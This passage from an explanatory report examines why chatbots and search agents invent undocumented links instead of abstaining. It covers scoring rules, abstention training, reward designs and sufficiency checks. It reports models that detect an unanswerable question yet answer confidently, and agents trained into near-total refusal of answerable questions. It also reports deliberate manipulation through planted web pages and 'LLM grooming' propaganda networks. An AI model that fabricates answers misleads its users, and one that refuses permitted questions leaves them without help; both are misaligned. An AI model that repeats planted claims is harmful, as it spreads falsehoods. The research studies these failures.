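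### Objections to the confidence rule

Some tests already penalise fabrication, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a few such tests can't outweigh the many popular ones that reward guessing. Better search can't push accuracy to 100% either, because some questions have no available answer whatever the model does. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of their argument published in Nature, makes this point with the example of an unlisted birthday. An undocumented link between two entities is similar.

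They concede that users rarely say how confident an answer should be, so a test with a stated penalty for wrong answers differs from ordinary use. A developer could set a confidence threshold in the system prompt, but one that suits a trivia question would be too low for an accusation of fraud.

The rule also depends on the model's confidence being roughly right. A model that is 80% confident in a guess with a 30% chance of being right will answer when t is 0.75, and will lose 1.8 points on average. Kalai and colleagues found such overconfidence in four leading models from 2025. Using the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA, they compared single answers with a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. The table shows the same responses scored in two ways.

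| Model | Correct, single answer | Correct, with safeguard | Score with 1-point penalty, single answer | Score with 1-point penalty, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy but raised its score under a scheme that deducts a point for each error. A developer who compares models by accuracy would therefore reject the safeguard.

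In a second round, the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question. The models abstained more when the threshold was higher, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four averaged below zero without the safeguard, so a program that always wrote "I don't know" would have scored higher. Stating the rule helps a model only to the extent that it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Cheang and colleagues found that this is hardest when an error draws on strong associations with a familiar name.

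The rule is also weak for undocumented links because it rewards a correct answer even when no source supports it. If the guess about Brimstad happens to be right, it earns the full point, although it is still a fabrication.

The argument is also about incentives and does not measure how much test scores have shaped any particular chatbot. Measuring that requires changing the training and counting how often the chatbot abstains.

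### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning training

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), at Meta, built *AbstentionBench* from 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions and tested 20 models. Some of the questions have answers, while others call for abstention for one of six reasons:

- nobody knows the answer
- the question has a false premise
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
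- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the accompanying text lacks a necessary detail
- the user's intention is unclear

The main measure was recall, the share of questions requiring abstention on which the model abstained. Pointing out a flaw in the question or expressing uncertainty also counted as abstaining. A small Llama model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

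To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models from early 2025 with the ordinary chat models they were based on. They compared a DeepSeek R1 model with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even on questions in mathematics and science, the subjects this training focuses on, where they often invented the missing information. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or fell.

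The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their working but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that such models detect internally that a problem can't be solved but fail to abstain.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly rose during training on example answers and on preferences, then fell in the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The rise during preference training contrasts with the argument in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) that training on human preferences encourages guessing, because people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones.

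The exception was questions whose accompanying text lacks a necessary detail. Abstention on these dropped sharply during training on example answers, perhaps because the examples included few such questions. Of the six types, this one is closest to a question about an undocumented link, since the model has relevant text that doesn't contain the answer.

Larger models did hardly better than smaller ones. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on models from 2026. The few newer figures point to large differences between companies. The website Live in the Future lists hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. GPT-5.5 also got 57% of the questions right, so the rate must be a share of the remaining 43%. It therefore answered about 37% of all questions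 wrongly and abstained on only 6%. (The site divides 86 by 57 and reports 1.5 wrong answers for every right one, but the correct ratio is about 0.65.) None of these figures covers undocumented links, but GPT-5.4 tends to answer questions that have a broken middle step, which suggests that the problem persists in newer models.

### Why search agents learn not to report a failed search

A search agent is a model that decides what to search for and when to stop. Developers commonly train one with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions, a program scores the results, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely.

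Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a widely copied recipe in *Search-R1*. The model alternates between reasoning and searching until it gives an answer or reaches a limit. Only then does it receive a reward, which depends on a single comparison:

reward = 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer, otherwise 0

The recipe improved a seven-billion-parameter model's performance by 41% over ordinary RAG methods across seven sets of questions. But the prompt has no instructions for when a search finds nothing, and a justified "not found" never matches the reference answer.

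Suppose that, in eight attempts at one question, a model guesses correctly once, guesses wrongly four times and honestly reports "not found" three times. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward is 1/8, or 0.125. One common training method favours attempts that score above the average and discourages those below it. The correct guess is 0.875 above the average, while the wrong guesses and the "not found" reports are all 0.125 below it, so the method discourages both equally. If every guess had been wrong, all eight rewards would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

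In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) took a Wikipedia index and deleted the passage that answered each question, then kept searching and deleting until no passage containing the answer came up. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with the Search-R1 recipe and a prompt that permitted abstention. Within 100 training steps, the model's abstention rate on these questions fell from 47% to between 3% and 14%, depending on the run.

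Every model tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often with the evidence deleted than with it in place. The untrained model's 47% abstention rate therefore reflects general caution more than an ability to recognise missing evidence, and training removed most of that caution.

The prompt also affected how often the model abstained. On questions whose evidence had been deleted, the published Search-R1 model abstained 0.2% of the time with its own prompt and 36.6% of the time when Yang and colleagues gave it a prompt that permitted abstention. Its training had never offered abstention as an option, so the model had presumably not learned that abstaining earns no reward.

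### Rewarding abstention

The obvious fix is to reward abstention more than a wrong answer. *To Answer or to Abstain* tested several versions of this reward on a seven-billion-parameter search agent. When training started from the ordinary chat model, a reward of 0.05 for abstaining, compared with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, made the agent refuse 99.9% of the questions. Refusing is easier than searching in several steps, and it always earns the reward.

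A detail of the training method may also have contributed. GRPO, the method used there, samples a group of attempts at each question and converts each reward into an advantage, which determines how strongly training favours or discourages that attempt:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

When no attempt in a group is right, dividing by the standard deviation gives a tiny reward for abstaining the same effect as a large one. For example, if six of eight attempts are wrong and two abstain, a 1-point penalty for errors gives an average of −0.75, with the abstentions 0.75 above it and the errors 0.25 below. A 9-point penalty increases those distances to 6.75 and 2.25, but dividing by the standard deviation gives 1.73 and −0.58 in both cases. In a test by Yang and colleagues, a penalty of only 0.1 with this division raised abstention on answerable questions to between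 61% and 79% within 50 steps.

He, He and colleagues (2026) identify the same division as one reason an earlier attempt to train models on Kalai and colleagues' rule had failed. That attempt stated a different threshold with each question, but the model behaved the same way at every threshold. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, they subtract the average without dividing. But then a few high-threshold questions can dominate training, because the penalty t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1. They therefore multiply all rewards for a question by (1 − t)ᵇ and raise b gradually from 0 to 1. The factor is the same for every outcome, so answering still has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when confidence exceeds t.

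With these changes, a model with four billion parameters learned to follow the threshold in its prompt. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, average abstention across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model was still overconfident at a threshold of 0.9, where its accuracy should have been at least 90%. The benchmarks covered mathematics, science and factual knowledge, and did not test search agents.

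*To Answer or to Abstain* takes another approach, in which the reward for abstaining depends on the question. The researchers first measure how often an agent without abstention training answers each question correctly. If its success rate is p, the basic reward for abstaining is:

reward for abstaining = 1 − pᵞ

The exponent γ, called the courage factor, lies between 0 and 1, and lower values encourage answering. For a question the agent gets right 30% of the time, abstaining earns 0.7 with γ at 1 but only about 0.21 with γ at 0.2. The program also lowers the reward when the agent abstains more than expected and raises it when the agent abstains less.

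Training on unanswerable questions gave inconsistent results in the same experiments. When these questions made up 30% of the training set, an agent trained from the ordinary chat model refused 52% of the test questions, and its share of correct answers fell from 47% to 31%. An agent that had first learned from a stronger model's worked examples refused only 2%. In both cases, the reward had no separate value for abstention.

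*EchoSpec* combines both ideas. Its training set includes questions whose evidence has been deleted, and abstaining on them earns 1 point. Abstaining on an answerable question earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 0.1. A correct answer earns 1 if the agent retrieved the passage that states it and only 0.25 if it didn't. This partly addresses the weakness in Kalai and colleagues' rule, because a lucky guess earns less than a supported answer.

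### The cost in refused questions

An agent can avoid every fabrication by refusing every question, so a drop in fabrications means little without a count of the correct answers lost. *To Answer or to Abstain* tests the agents on questions that all have answers and counts correct answers, refusals and errors. All the agents had first learned from worked examples. The table's first three columns give the paper's averages over three sets of questions, with the errors inferred from the other two figures. The last two columns apply Kalai and colleagues' rule to those averages, in points per 100 questions.

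| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Refused | Wrong | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% | 11.6 | −75.6 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% | 21.5 | −33.1 |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 13.3% | 29.3 | 2.7 |
| By question, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% | 25.0 | −30.8 |
| By question, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 15.9% | 29.9 | −1.9 |

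The researchers prefer the version with γ at 0.2, which is a good trade-off because it avoids almost seven errors for every correct answer it loses. It clearly beats the fixed reward of 0.2, which prevents about as many errors but loses more correct answers. Their combined measure gives equal weight to the share of all questions answered correctly and to accuracy among the questions answered. If errors do serious harm, however, the more cautious agents are preferable, and the fixed reward of 0.8 does slightly better than either version of the new method. For a chatbot that might accuse a company of fraud, refusing 44% of answerable questions could be the better choice.

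This test can't show whether an agent abstains for the right reason, because none of its questions lacked evidence. Yang and colleagues measured that more directly by asking the same questions with the evidence in place and with it deleted. Their agent based on Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 27.8% of the questions with intact evidence and 37.6% of those with deleted evidence, a difference of only about 10 points. A version based on Llama 3.1 8B did much better, with rates of 25.0% and 52.5%, a difference of 27.5 points, but that result comes from a single training run.

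Some of the abstentions may have been reasonable even when the evidence was intact, because the agent may not have found the passage in the index.

Yang and colleagues also report that the agent from *To Answer or to Abstain* never abstained when the evidence was deleted. That result is doubtful because their figures imply that the agent also abstained on almost no ordinary questions, whereas its developers recorded refusals on about a fifth. Yang and colleagues may have used a prompt that didn't offer abstention, or failed to recognise the agent's way of refusing.

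AbstentionBench measures over-refusal by precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate. Precision was generally high, so over-refusal was a minor problem in the models it covered, few of which were specifically trained to abstain.

*To Answer or to Abstain* warns that an agent rewarded according to its past success will refuse more often on subjects where models do poorly, such as minority cultures and topics documented mainly in less widely used languages. Users who ask about a link between two people in such a field could be told that there isn't enough information, even when the link is well documented.

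## When the only pages that make the link are unreliable

A search agent that has learned to abstain when no page states a link has no obvious reason to abstain when a page does state it. But that page may be a joke, a deliberate falsehood or machine-generated text. In a data void, few better pages compete with it, so it can top the search results, and a chatbot may repeat its claim with a citation. Searching the cited page for the claim would have exposed the Munich error, but it doesn't help here because the page does contain the claim.

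### How a reporter became a hot-dog champion

In 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested how little effort this takes. He described the experiment in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. A search specialist had told him that people were influencing chatbots by publishing articles on their own websites, so he wrote one titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". In it, he claimed that competitive hot-dog eating was very popular among technology journalists and that a recent contest in South Dakota, which never took place, had settled who was best. He ranked himself first, followed by real colleagues who had agreed to appear and some invented ones.

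Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reported that Germain's effort took about 20 minutes, and that the topic was easy to dominate because Google's figures showed a flat line for searches on it. Within 24 hours, Google's AI and ChatGPT were presenting his ranking as fact. Germain is a real reporter with many published articles, and plenty of pages cover competitive eating, but nobody had written about him in connection with competitive eating until he did.

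He did the same with an article about invented traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for the subject during the recording, an AI Overview named a "Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland" who directed traffic with hoops.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the hot-dog title from Germain by publishing an article about a later contest in Paris that she had supposedly won, but the AI kept naming him. Germain thinks this was mainly because several other pages had repeated his claim by then, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false. This is one reporter's guess about one failed attempt, but it is a reason not to count every page that mentions a claim as support for it.

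Germain also found AI answers about health products and personal finance that relied on promotional material. He cited a study of requests for the best product of some kind, where in about 44% of cases ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post that ranked the company first.

### How often a single planted page succeeds

Guerra and colleagues measured the effect more systematically. They invented 56 harmless false claims, published a web page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. Of the 504 answers, 31% used, cited or listed the planted page, and most of those answers cited it for its content. The type of website made the largest difference.

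| Where the page was | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established website | 78.3% | 38.3% | 51.7% |
| New website that Google had indexed | 14.3% | 42.9% | 30.2% |
| New website left for search engines to find | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The user's tone affected how often the chatbot expressed doubt, but had no large effect on whether the planted page appeared. Of the 149 answers that used or cited a planted page, 27% contained a warning or a hedge. The share was 41% for sceptical questions and 16% for neutral ones.

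The most successful pages attached an invented claim to a recent real event. These pages come closest to the case of an undocumented link, because only the connection is new. One page described the green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi as coordinated political branding, and all nine answers on the subject cited it. Another page tied a fictional start-up to Singapore's 2026 budget, and eight of nine answers cited it.

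The effect of very heavy coverage of the real event is less clear. The researchers included one such case, a claim connecting the Epstein scandal with the acrylic-nail trade, and only one of nine answers used it. Good pages about a famous subject may crowd out a planted one, but a page about an international energy agency's assembly, a far less famous event, did no better.

### Satire and machine-written pages

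A data void can also fill with unreliable pages without anyone intending to deceive a chatbot. Soon after Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, one of them recommended eating at least one small rock a day and attributed the advice to geologists at Berkeley. At the end of that month, Google explained that the question fell into a "data void" or "information gap". Hardly anyone had written seriously about how many rocks to eat, but a geological software company had republished a satirical article on the subject on its site, which seemed to have some authority on rocks. Google responded by limiting the use of satire in its overviews.

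AI-generated pages are a newer source of weak material. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing, classified about 16% of the distinct sources the chatbots cited as AI-generated, with the highest share for questions about the environment.

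That figure depends on the detector's accuracy, and a machine-written page can be correct. The questions also weren't chosen for their lack of good sources, so the study doesn't show how often machine-written pages fill data voids. But it shows that chatbots cite them even on ordinary subjects, where better pages presumably exist.

Allaham and Diakopoulos also cite research showing that reputable news sites block AI companies' crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. A chatbot may therefore encounter a void where a person with a browser would not. If the only newspaper that covered Orvick's work for Brimstad blocks the crawler, its article becomes a missed link, and the chatbot may find only an unreliable blog on the same subject.

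### The dispute over Russian propaganda

The best-known argument about unreliable sources in chatbots concerns the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, argues that the network's purpose is to influence AI models more than human readers. She calls this tactic "LLM grooming".

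Some of the claims she describes are invented links between well-documented entities. Russian operations spread the story that Ukraine's president had spent stolen Western aid on a superyacht, a Tuscan villa and a hotel in Cyprus. One version, as a triple, was:

(Volodymyr Zelenskyy, bought, My Legacy)

My Legacy is the yacht. Multiple chatbots repeated such stories as fact and cited Russian propaganda sites.

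NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025 on false claims that the Pravda network had spread. Gizmodo's *Russia Is Grooming Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources* reports that the chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55% of answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real response in 18.22%. As evidence of intent, Sadeghi quotes John Mark Dougan, a pro-Kremlin propagandist, who told a Moscow audience that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

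Alyukov and colleagues found a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, their audit of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Five of the 13 prompts came from NewsGuard, three covered false claims that major media had widely debunked, and five matched details that appeared only in Pravda stories. The researchers ran each prompt four times per chatbot in both Manchester and Bern in April 2025. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site.

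Of those 34 references, 14 came in response to NewsGuard's prompts, 20 to the obscure Pravda details, and none to the widely debunked claims. The researchers concluded that chatbots cite these sites because better sources are missing, not because anyone has successfully groomed the chatbots.

Neither test establishes where the false answers came from. NewsGuard found that chatbots often repeated the claims it chose, but Alyukov and colleagues object that it did not publish its full prompts or its rules for classifying answers, and that it confused repeating a claim with flagging it as disinformation. NewsGuard did count debunks separately, so the last objection probably concerns answers that fell between repeating and flagging. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells AI developers a product for filtering out false claims. A chatbot's citation of a Pravda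 page shows only that a search found the page, not that the network's articles changed the model in training.

In the other audit, only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so at least 17 of the 21 false answers must have come from something else, such as other websites, the model's training or a guess. Propaganda learned in training would not appear as a link. There is therefore fairly good evidence that data voids explain the citations, but only weak evidence that they explain the false answers. The results also depend heavily on the product. Copilot produced almost all the Pravda references, and Gemini produced 14 of the 21 false answers.

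The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. Sadeghi, too, writes that chatbots do well on heavily covered events, such as the massacre in Bucha, and fail where credible reporting is sparse. A void and a deliberate campaign can contribute to the same error, because the campaign publishes an unreliable page and no reliable page competes with it. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a campaign aimed at voids would concentrate on niche topics, whereas the Pravda sites translate almost everything. But a network that republishes millions of articles will fill many small voids whether or not it aims at them.

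Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, report that 11 AI tools tested on the same ten pro-China falsehoods in both languages repeated them in 33% of Mandarin answers and 24% of English answers. NewsGuard attributes the gap to differences in the sources and systems behind the answers. This fits the data-void explanation but doesn't exclude deliberate influence, since state-sponsored content dominates the material available in Mandarin.

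The remedies differ according to how the material reaches the chatbot. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, reports that the model's developers removed the Pravda network's sites from its training data. Removing them does not affect pages the model might later receive from a live search.

Live search appears to have helped chatbots debunk more false claims but also led them to repeat more. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, which reposts NewsGuard's findings, chatbots declined to answer 31% of NewsGuard's questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had gained access to the live web. Over the same period, the share of responses with false claims rose from 18% to 35%. If the remaining responses were all debunks, the share of debunks also rose, from 51% to 65%. Fewer refusals don't explain the whole increase in errors, because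 false claims also rose from 26% to 35% of the questions the chatbots answered. The models also changed during that year, so search may not be responsible for all of these shifts.

### Chatbots compared with search engines

Chatbots did better in a newer test. NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026, and the US broadcaster NPR put them to six chatbots and four search engines. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that the chatbots failed to challenge the narrative in 12 of 180 answers (7%), and the search engines failed to do so on 18 of 120 results pages (15%).

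NPR failed a results page only if every relevant link on it gave false information. This lenient rule makes the search engines' higher failure rate more striking. But the chatbots debunked the narratives in only about three quarters of their answers, and roughly 30 other answers neither clearly failed nor clearly corrected the user. The size of the chatbots' lead depends on how one counts those answers.

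The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary links below them, although most still debunked the claim. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and were mostly wrong. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the supposed failures still gave useful context and links.

Rare questions are the relevant ones for data voids, but these were not quite about undocumented links. One was why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a monastery that Russia had shelled in June. All six chatbots rejected the premise. A search could find reports of who had shelled the monastery, whereas there is usually no such evidence against an undocumented link.

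### Does filling the void with a reliable page work?

One remedy is to publish a reliable page where none exists. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search companies work with news organisations to do this in advance. A study by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers gives this idea some support. They tested models on false narratives with little credible coverage. Abu-Fadel reports that the models rejected 93% of narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of those that none had.

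That 17-point difference may overstate the effect of the fact checks. Fact-checkers tend to choose claims that already attract attention, and those claims probably have other critical coverage too. Some claims are also easier to disprove than others.

Testing the same claims before and after a fact check is published avoids much of this problem. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, did so with AI-generated images and false claims about subjects such as wars and royal quarrels. Multiple models gave it misinformation both before and after its articles came out. A reliable page is therefore not always enough, even when it addresses the claim directly, though the articles may still have improved some answers. A new page also has to rank high enough for the search to return it, and the model has to give it more weight than the older pages that make the claim.

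Even if this worked perfectly, it would mostly help after a false link had spread, because people rarely deny a claim before anyone has made it.

### Why ten pages may be one source

When several pages state a link, a system might treat their agreement as confirmation. That is reasonable only if each page got the information independently. Sadeghi notes that the Pravda sites republish stories from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. A hundred of these sites with the same article therefore amount to one source.

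Probability theory shows how much this matters. A likelihood ratio compares how likely a source is to state a link if it is real with how likely it is to do so if it isn't. For independent sources, the ratios multiply:

odds after reading = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × …

Suppose the odds that Orvick designed for Brimstad are 1 to 99 before the search, and that a hobby website is three times as likely to state the link if it is real than if it is not. One such website raises the odds to 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%. Four independent ones raise them to 81 to 99, or 45%. But if three of the four copied the first, they would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true, so they add no evidence and the probability stays at about 3%. A system that counted the copies as independent sources would overestimate the probability by a factor of about 15.

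Identical sentences are a clear sign of copying, and so is a shared mistake, such as the same wrong year for a lamp. Publication dates can help identify the original. But a language model can reword an article in seconds, so different wording is weak evidence that pages are independent. It is better to check where each page could have got its information. An entry in Brimstad's own catalogue and an interview in which Orvick describes the job have separate origins, whereas ten lamp blogs that name no source may all have the same origin.

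Chatbots can also be part of the chain of copies. Sadeghi reports that NewsGuard has documented Chinese and Russian state media citing chatbots' answers to support their claims. If another chatbot finds those articles, a news outlet will seem to confirm the claim, although the outlet got it from a chatbot.

A story may also not come from its apparent publisher. In the NPR test, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, but the story came from a video that impersonated the magazine. A system that judged the story by Le Point's reputation would have wrongly treated it as reliable.

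Blocking known bad sites helps only for a while. By May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites, but they still repeated the same narratives and cited other propaganda outlets. The opposite approach is to rely on sources with a good record. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) uses fact-checking databases and published ratings of media outlets to assess the records of sources that chatbots cite.

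Many small outlets have no such record. *MEDIAREF* (2026), which tested models on writing background checks of news outlets, gives the example of The Jackson Sun, a local newspaper. One model wrote that there was no public record of the paper failing fact-checks. This may only mean that nobody had checked, though it sounds like praise. A hoax website set up the day before would also have no record of failing fact-checks.

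Treating every unrated outlet as unreliable would be a mistake too, because a small local paper may be the only one that reported on Orvick's work for Brimstad. Guerra and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and think people may have to judge which pages are planted and which are merely obscure.

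## Checking whether the sources support the link before answering

Even a page from a trustworthy publisher may not state the link the user asked about, so a system also needs to check the text. Before writing anything, it can test whether the retrieved passages are enough to answer the question. It can also draft an answer and then compare each claim with the passages.

### What counts as enough text

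*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) gives the usual definition of sufficient context. Retrieved text is sufficient if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in it. "Plausible" here means that it could be an answer to the question, so a question about a birthplace needs a place.

This is stricter than relevance. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025), two of the paper's co-authors, give the example of a question about which famous laboratory had the Room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage explaining what a 404 error means is highly relevant but insufficient. A passage that places Room 404 at CERN is sufficient. (The story is a myth, according to Robert Cailliau, who helped develop the web at CERN. The passage still meets the definition, which doesn't require the text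 to be true.)

A text entails a claim if the claim follows from it, so an entailment test needs a claim to check. A sufficiency test checks only whether the text supports some answer, so it is useful before the model has written one.

Joren and colleagues let a model combine facts but not infer connections that are absent from the text. For example, a model can't conclude that Bob was born in New York just because his mother was. It can if the text also says that Alice is his mother and that all her children were born in New York. The same rule excludes inferring a link from Orvick to Brimstad through Halden Glassworks. If the passages describe two women named Lena Orvick, they must also make clear which answer belongs to which woman.

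Whether a source is sufficient also depends on how the question is worded. The trade-fair programme that lists Orvick and Brimstad is insufficient for "Which lamps did Orvick design for Brimstad?" but arguably sufficient for "How is Orvick connected to Brimstad?", because "They exhibited at the same fair" is a plausible answer. A system could correctly judge the programme sufficient for the second question and still write that Orvick and Brimstad worked together.

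To apply the definition automatically, the researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro instructions and one worked example. They compared its verdicts with human labels on 115 difficult cases, including many where the text mentioned a name from the question but didn't answer it. Gemini matched the human labels 93% of the time. An entailment model that was also given the correct answer reached 83%, and searching the text for the correct answer reached 81%. A live system could use neither of these two methods, because it doesn't have the correct answer. With only 115 cases, Gemini's true accuracy could plausibly be between about 87% and 96%.

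### What the 2024 models did with insufficient text

Joren and colleagues used the rater to sort questions from three collections, then compared the models' answers. The models abstained less when given retrieved text, but by very different amounts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Gemini's 100% rate without the text was probably due partly to the prompt, so its drop may exaggerate the effect of the text.

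Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller open-weight model, answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly when it had no retrieved text and 66.1% when it had insufficient text. The questions with insufficient text may also have been harder. All these models are old, but newer ones still abstained too rarely in the search experiments described earlier.

The leading models still answered correctly 35 to 62% of the time when the text was insufficient. They had retained some answers from training, and others were easy to guess, as with yes-or-no questions. Sometimes the text supplied one missing step and the model's memory supplied the rest. A system that refused whenever the text was insufficient would therefore lose many correct answers.

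The loss would be small for undocumented links, but the system can't distinguish them from documented links that the search missed and the model learned in training.

### Selective generation

Since a strict rule would discard so many correct answers, Joren and colleagues combined sufficiency with the model's confidence. In this method, called selective generation, a small formula estimates how likely an answer is to be right, and the system abstains if the estimate is below a threshold. The standard formula for this purpose, logistic regression, can be written as:

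P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × confidence + c × sufficient))

Here "sufficient" is 1 or 0, and the constants a, b and c come from fitting the formula to answers whose correctness is known. For commercial models, confidence was the probability the model gave for its most likely answer. For open-weight models, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and had the model judge whether they were correct. A smaller rater read the text in chunks of 1,600 tokens and labeled it sufficient if any chunk was. This saves money but may miss an answer that requires facts from two chunks.

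Raising the threshold usually makes the remaining answers more accurate but lowers the answer rate, the share of questions the system answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. With a threshold, it might answer only 70 of them and get 52 right. It avoids 22 errors but also withholds 8 correct answers, so its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 60% to 74%.

Adding the sufficiency label raised the accuracy of the answers the models still gave by up to 2 to 10%, depending on the model, compared with using confidence alone. The gain exceeded 10% for Gemma on one question set when it answered few of the questions, and exceeded 5% for Gemini when it answered about 70%. On MuSiQue, the label made no difference for Gemma. Training models to write "I don't know" worked less well, because the trained models still made up answers more often than they abstained.

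Because the formula treats sufficiency as only one signal among others, a model's high confidence can outweigh a complete lack of evidence for a link. Models are often overconfident about familiar names, so a chatbot could assert a false link between two such names. When the question is about a relation, it would be safer to answer only if the text is sufficient to establish that relation.

### Newer tests of sufficiency

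Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, studied passages that name the right entities but lack the necessary fact. They told 12 open-weight models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents didn't contain the answer. The models still answered 40 to 99% of the 300 questions that had insufficient evidence. Some also refused as many as 30% of the questions that had sufficient evidence.

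They also found that some tests of sufficiency are too easy. If the insufficient cases pair a passage with an unrelated question, counting shared words identifies them almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993 (0.5 is chance). The same method scores 0.573 when people write the unanswerable questions about the passage itself. A question about Orvick and Brimstad shares many words with passages about either one, so it resembles the harder kind.

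Their own method, RINSE, runs before the model writes an answer. It combines three scores: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage contains a possible answer, and whether a small language model's internal state suggests that the passages together are sufficient. Given one sufficient and one insufficient set of passages, RINSE ranked the sufficient set higher 83.7% of the time. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, scored 78.4% with the instructions from *Sufficient Context*. Ties count as half, so a yes-or-no rater's score amounts to its average accuracy on sufficient and insufficient sets. The 93% from the original 115 cases therefore looks optimistic for harder material, although the test questions differed.

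One of the six collections, NeoQA, is a good stand-in for undocumented links because it consists of invented news, so no model can have learned the answers in training. RINSE scored 0.773 on it, while four methods that relied on a generated answer, including measures of the model's confidence, scored between 0.503 and 0.520, barely above chance.

Many errors remained when Chen and colleagues used RINSE to decide whether each of the 12 models should answer. On average, the models answered 51.1% of insufficient cases, down from 63.6%, and 78.3% of sufficient cases, down from 86.1%.

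Google has built a sufficiency check into a product for businesses. Rashtchian and Juan (2026) describe it in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*. A component compares the question, the retrieved passages and a draft answer, identifies what is missing and triggers another search for it. In their example, a doctor asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergies. The first search finds nothing about allergies, so the system searches again for "rashes".

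The product answered 90.1% of 824 test questions correctly when it also had to choose among four collections of documents. But the test compared its responses with known answers, so it doesn't show what happens when no answer exists. According to its description, the system keeps searching until the context is complete. If the link is undocumented, the context will never be complete, so such a system needs a limit on searches and must be allowed to decline to answer.

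### A check for each link in the draft

A sufficiency check gives one verdict on all the passages, but a model with sufficient text can still add an unsupported sentence. A link-level check examines each relation in the draft separately. Published systems contain most of the parts of the following procedure:

1. Split the draft into triples, and keep any date, place or other qualifier with its triple.
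2. For each triple, look for a passage that states the relation. A passage that only contains both names does not count.
3. Test whether the passage entails the triple, contradicts it or does neither.
4. Confirm that the names in the passage refer to the right entities.
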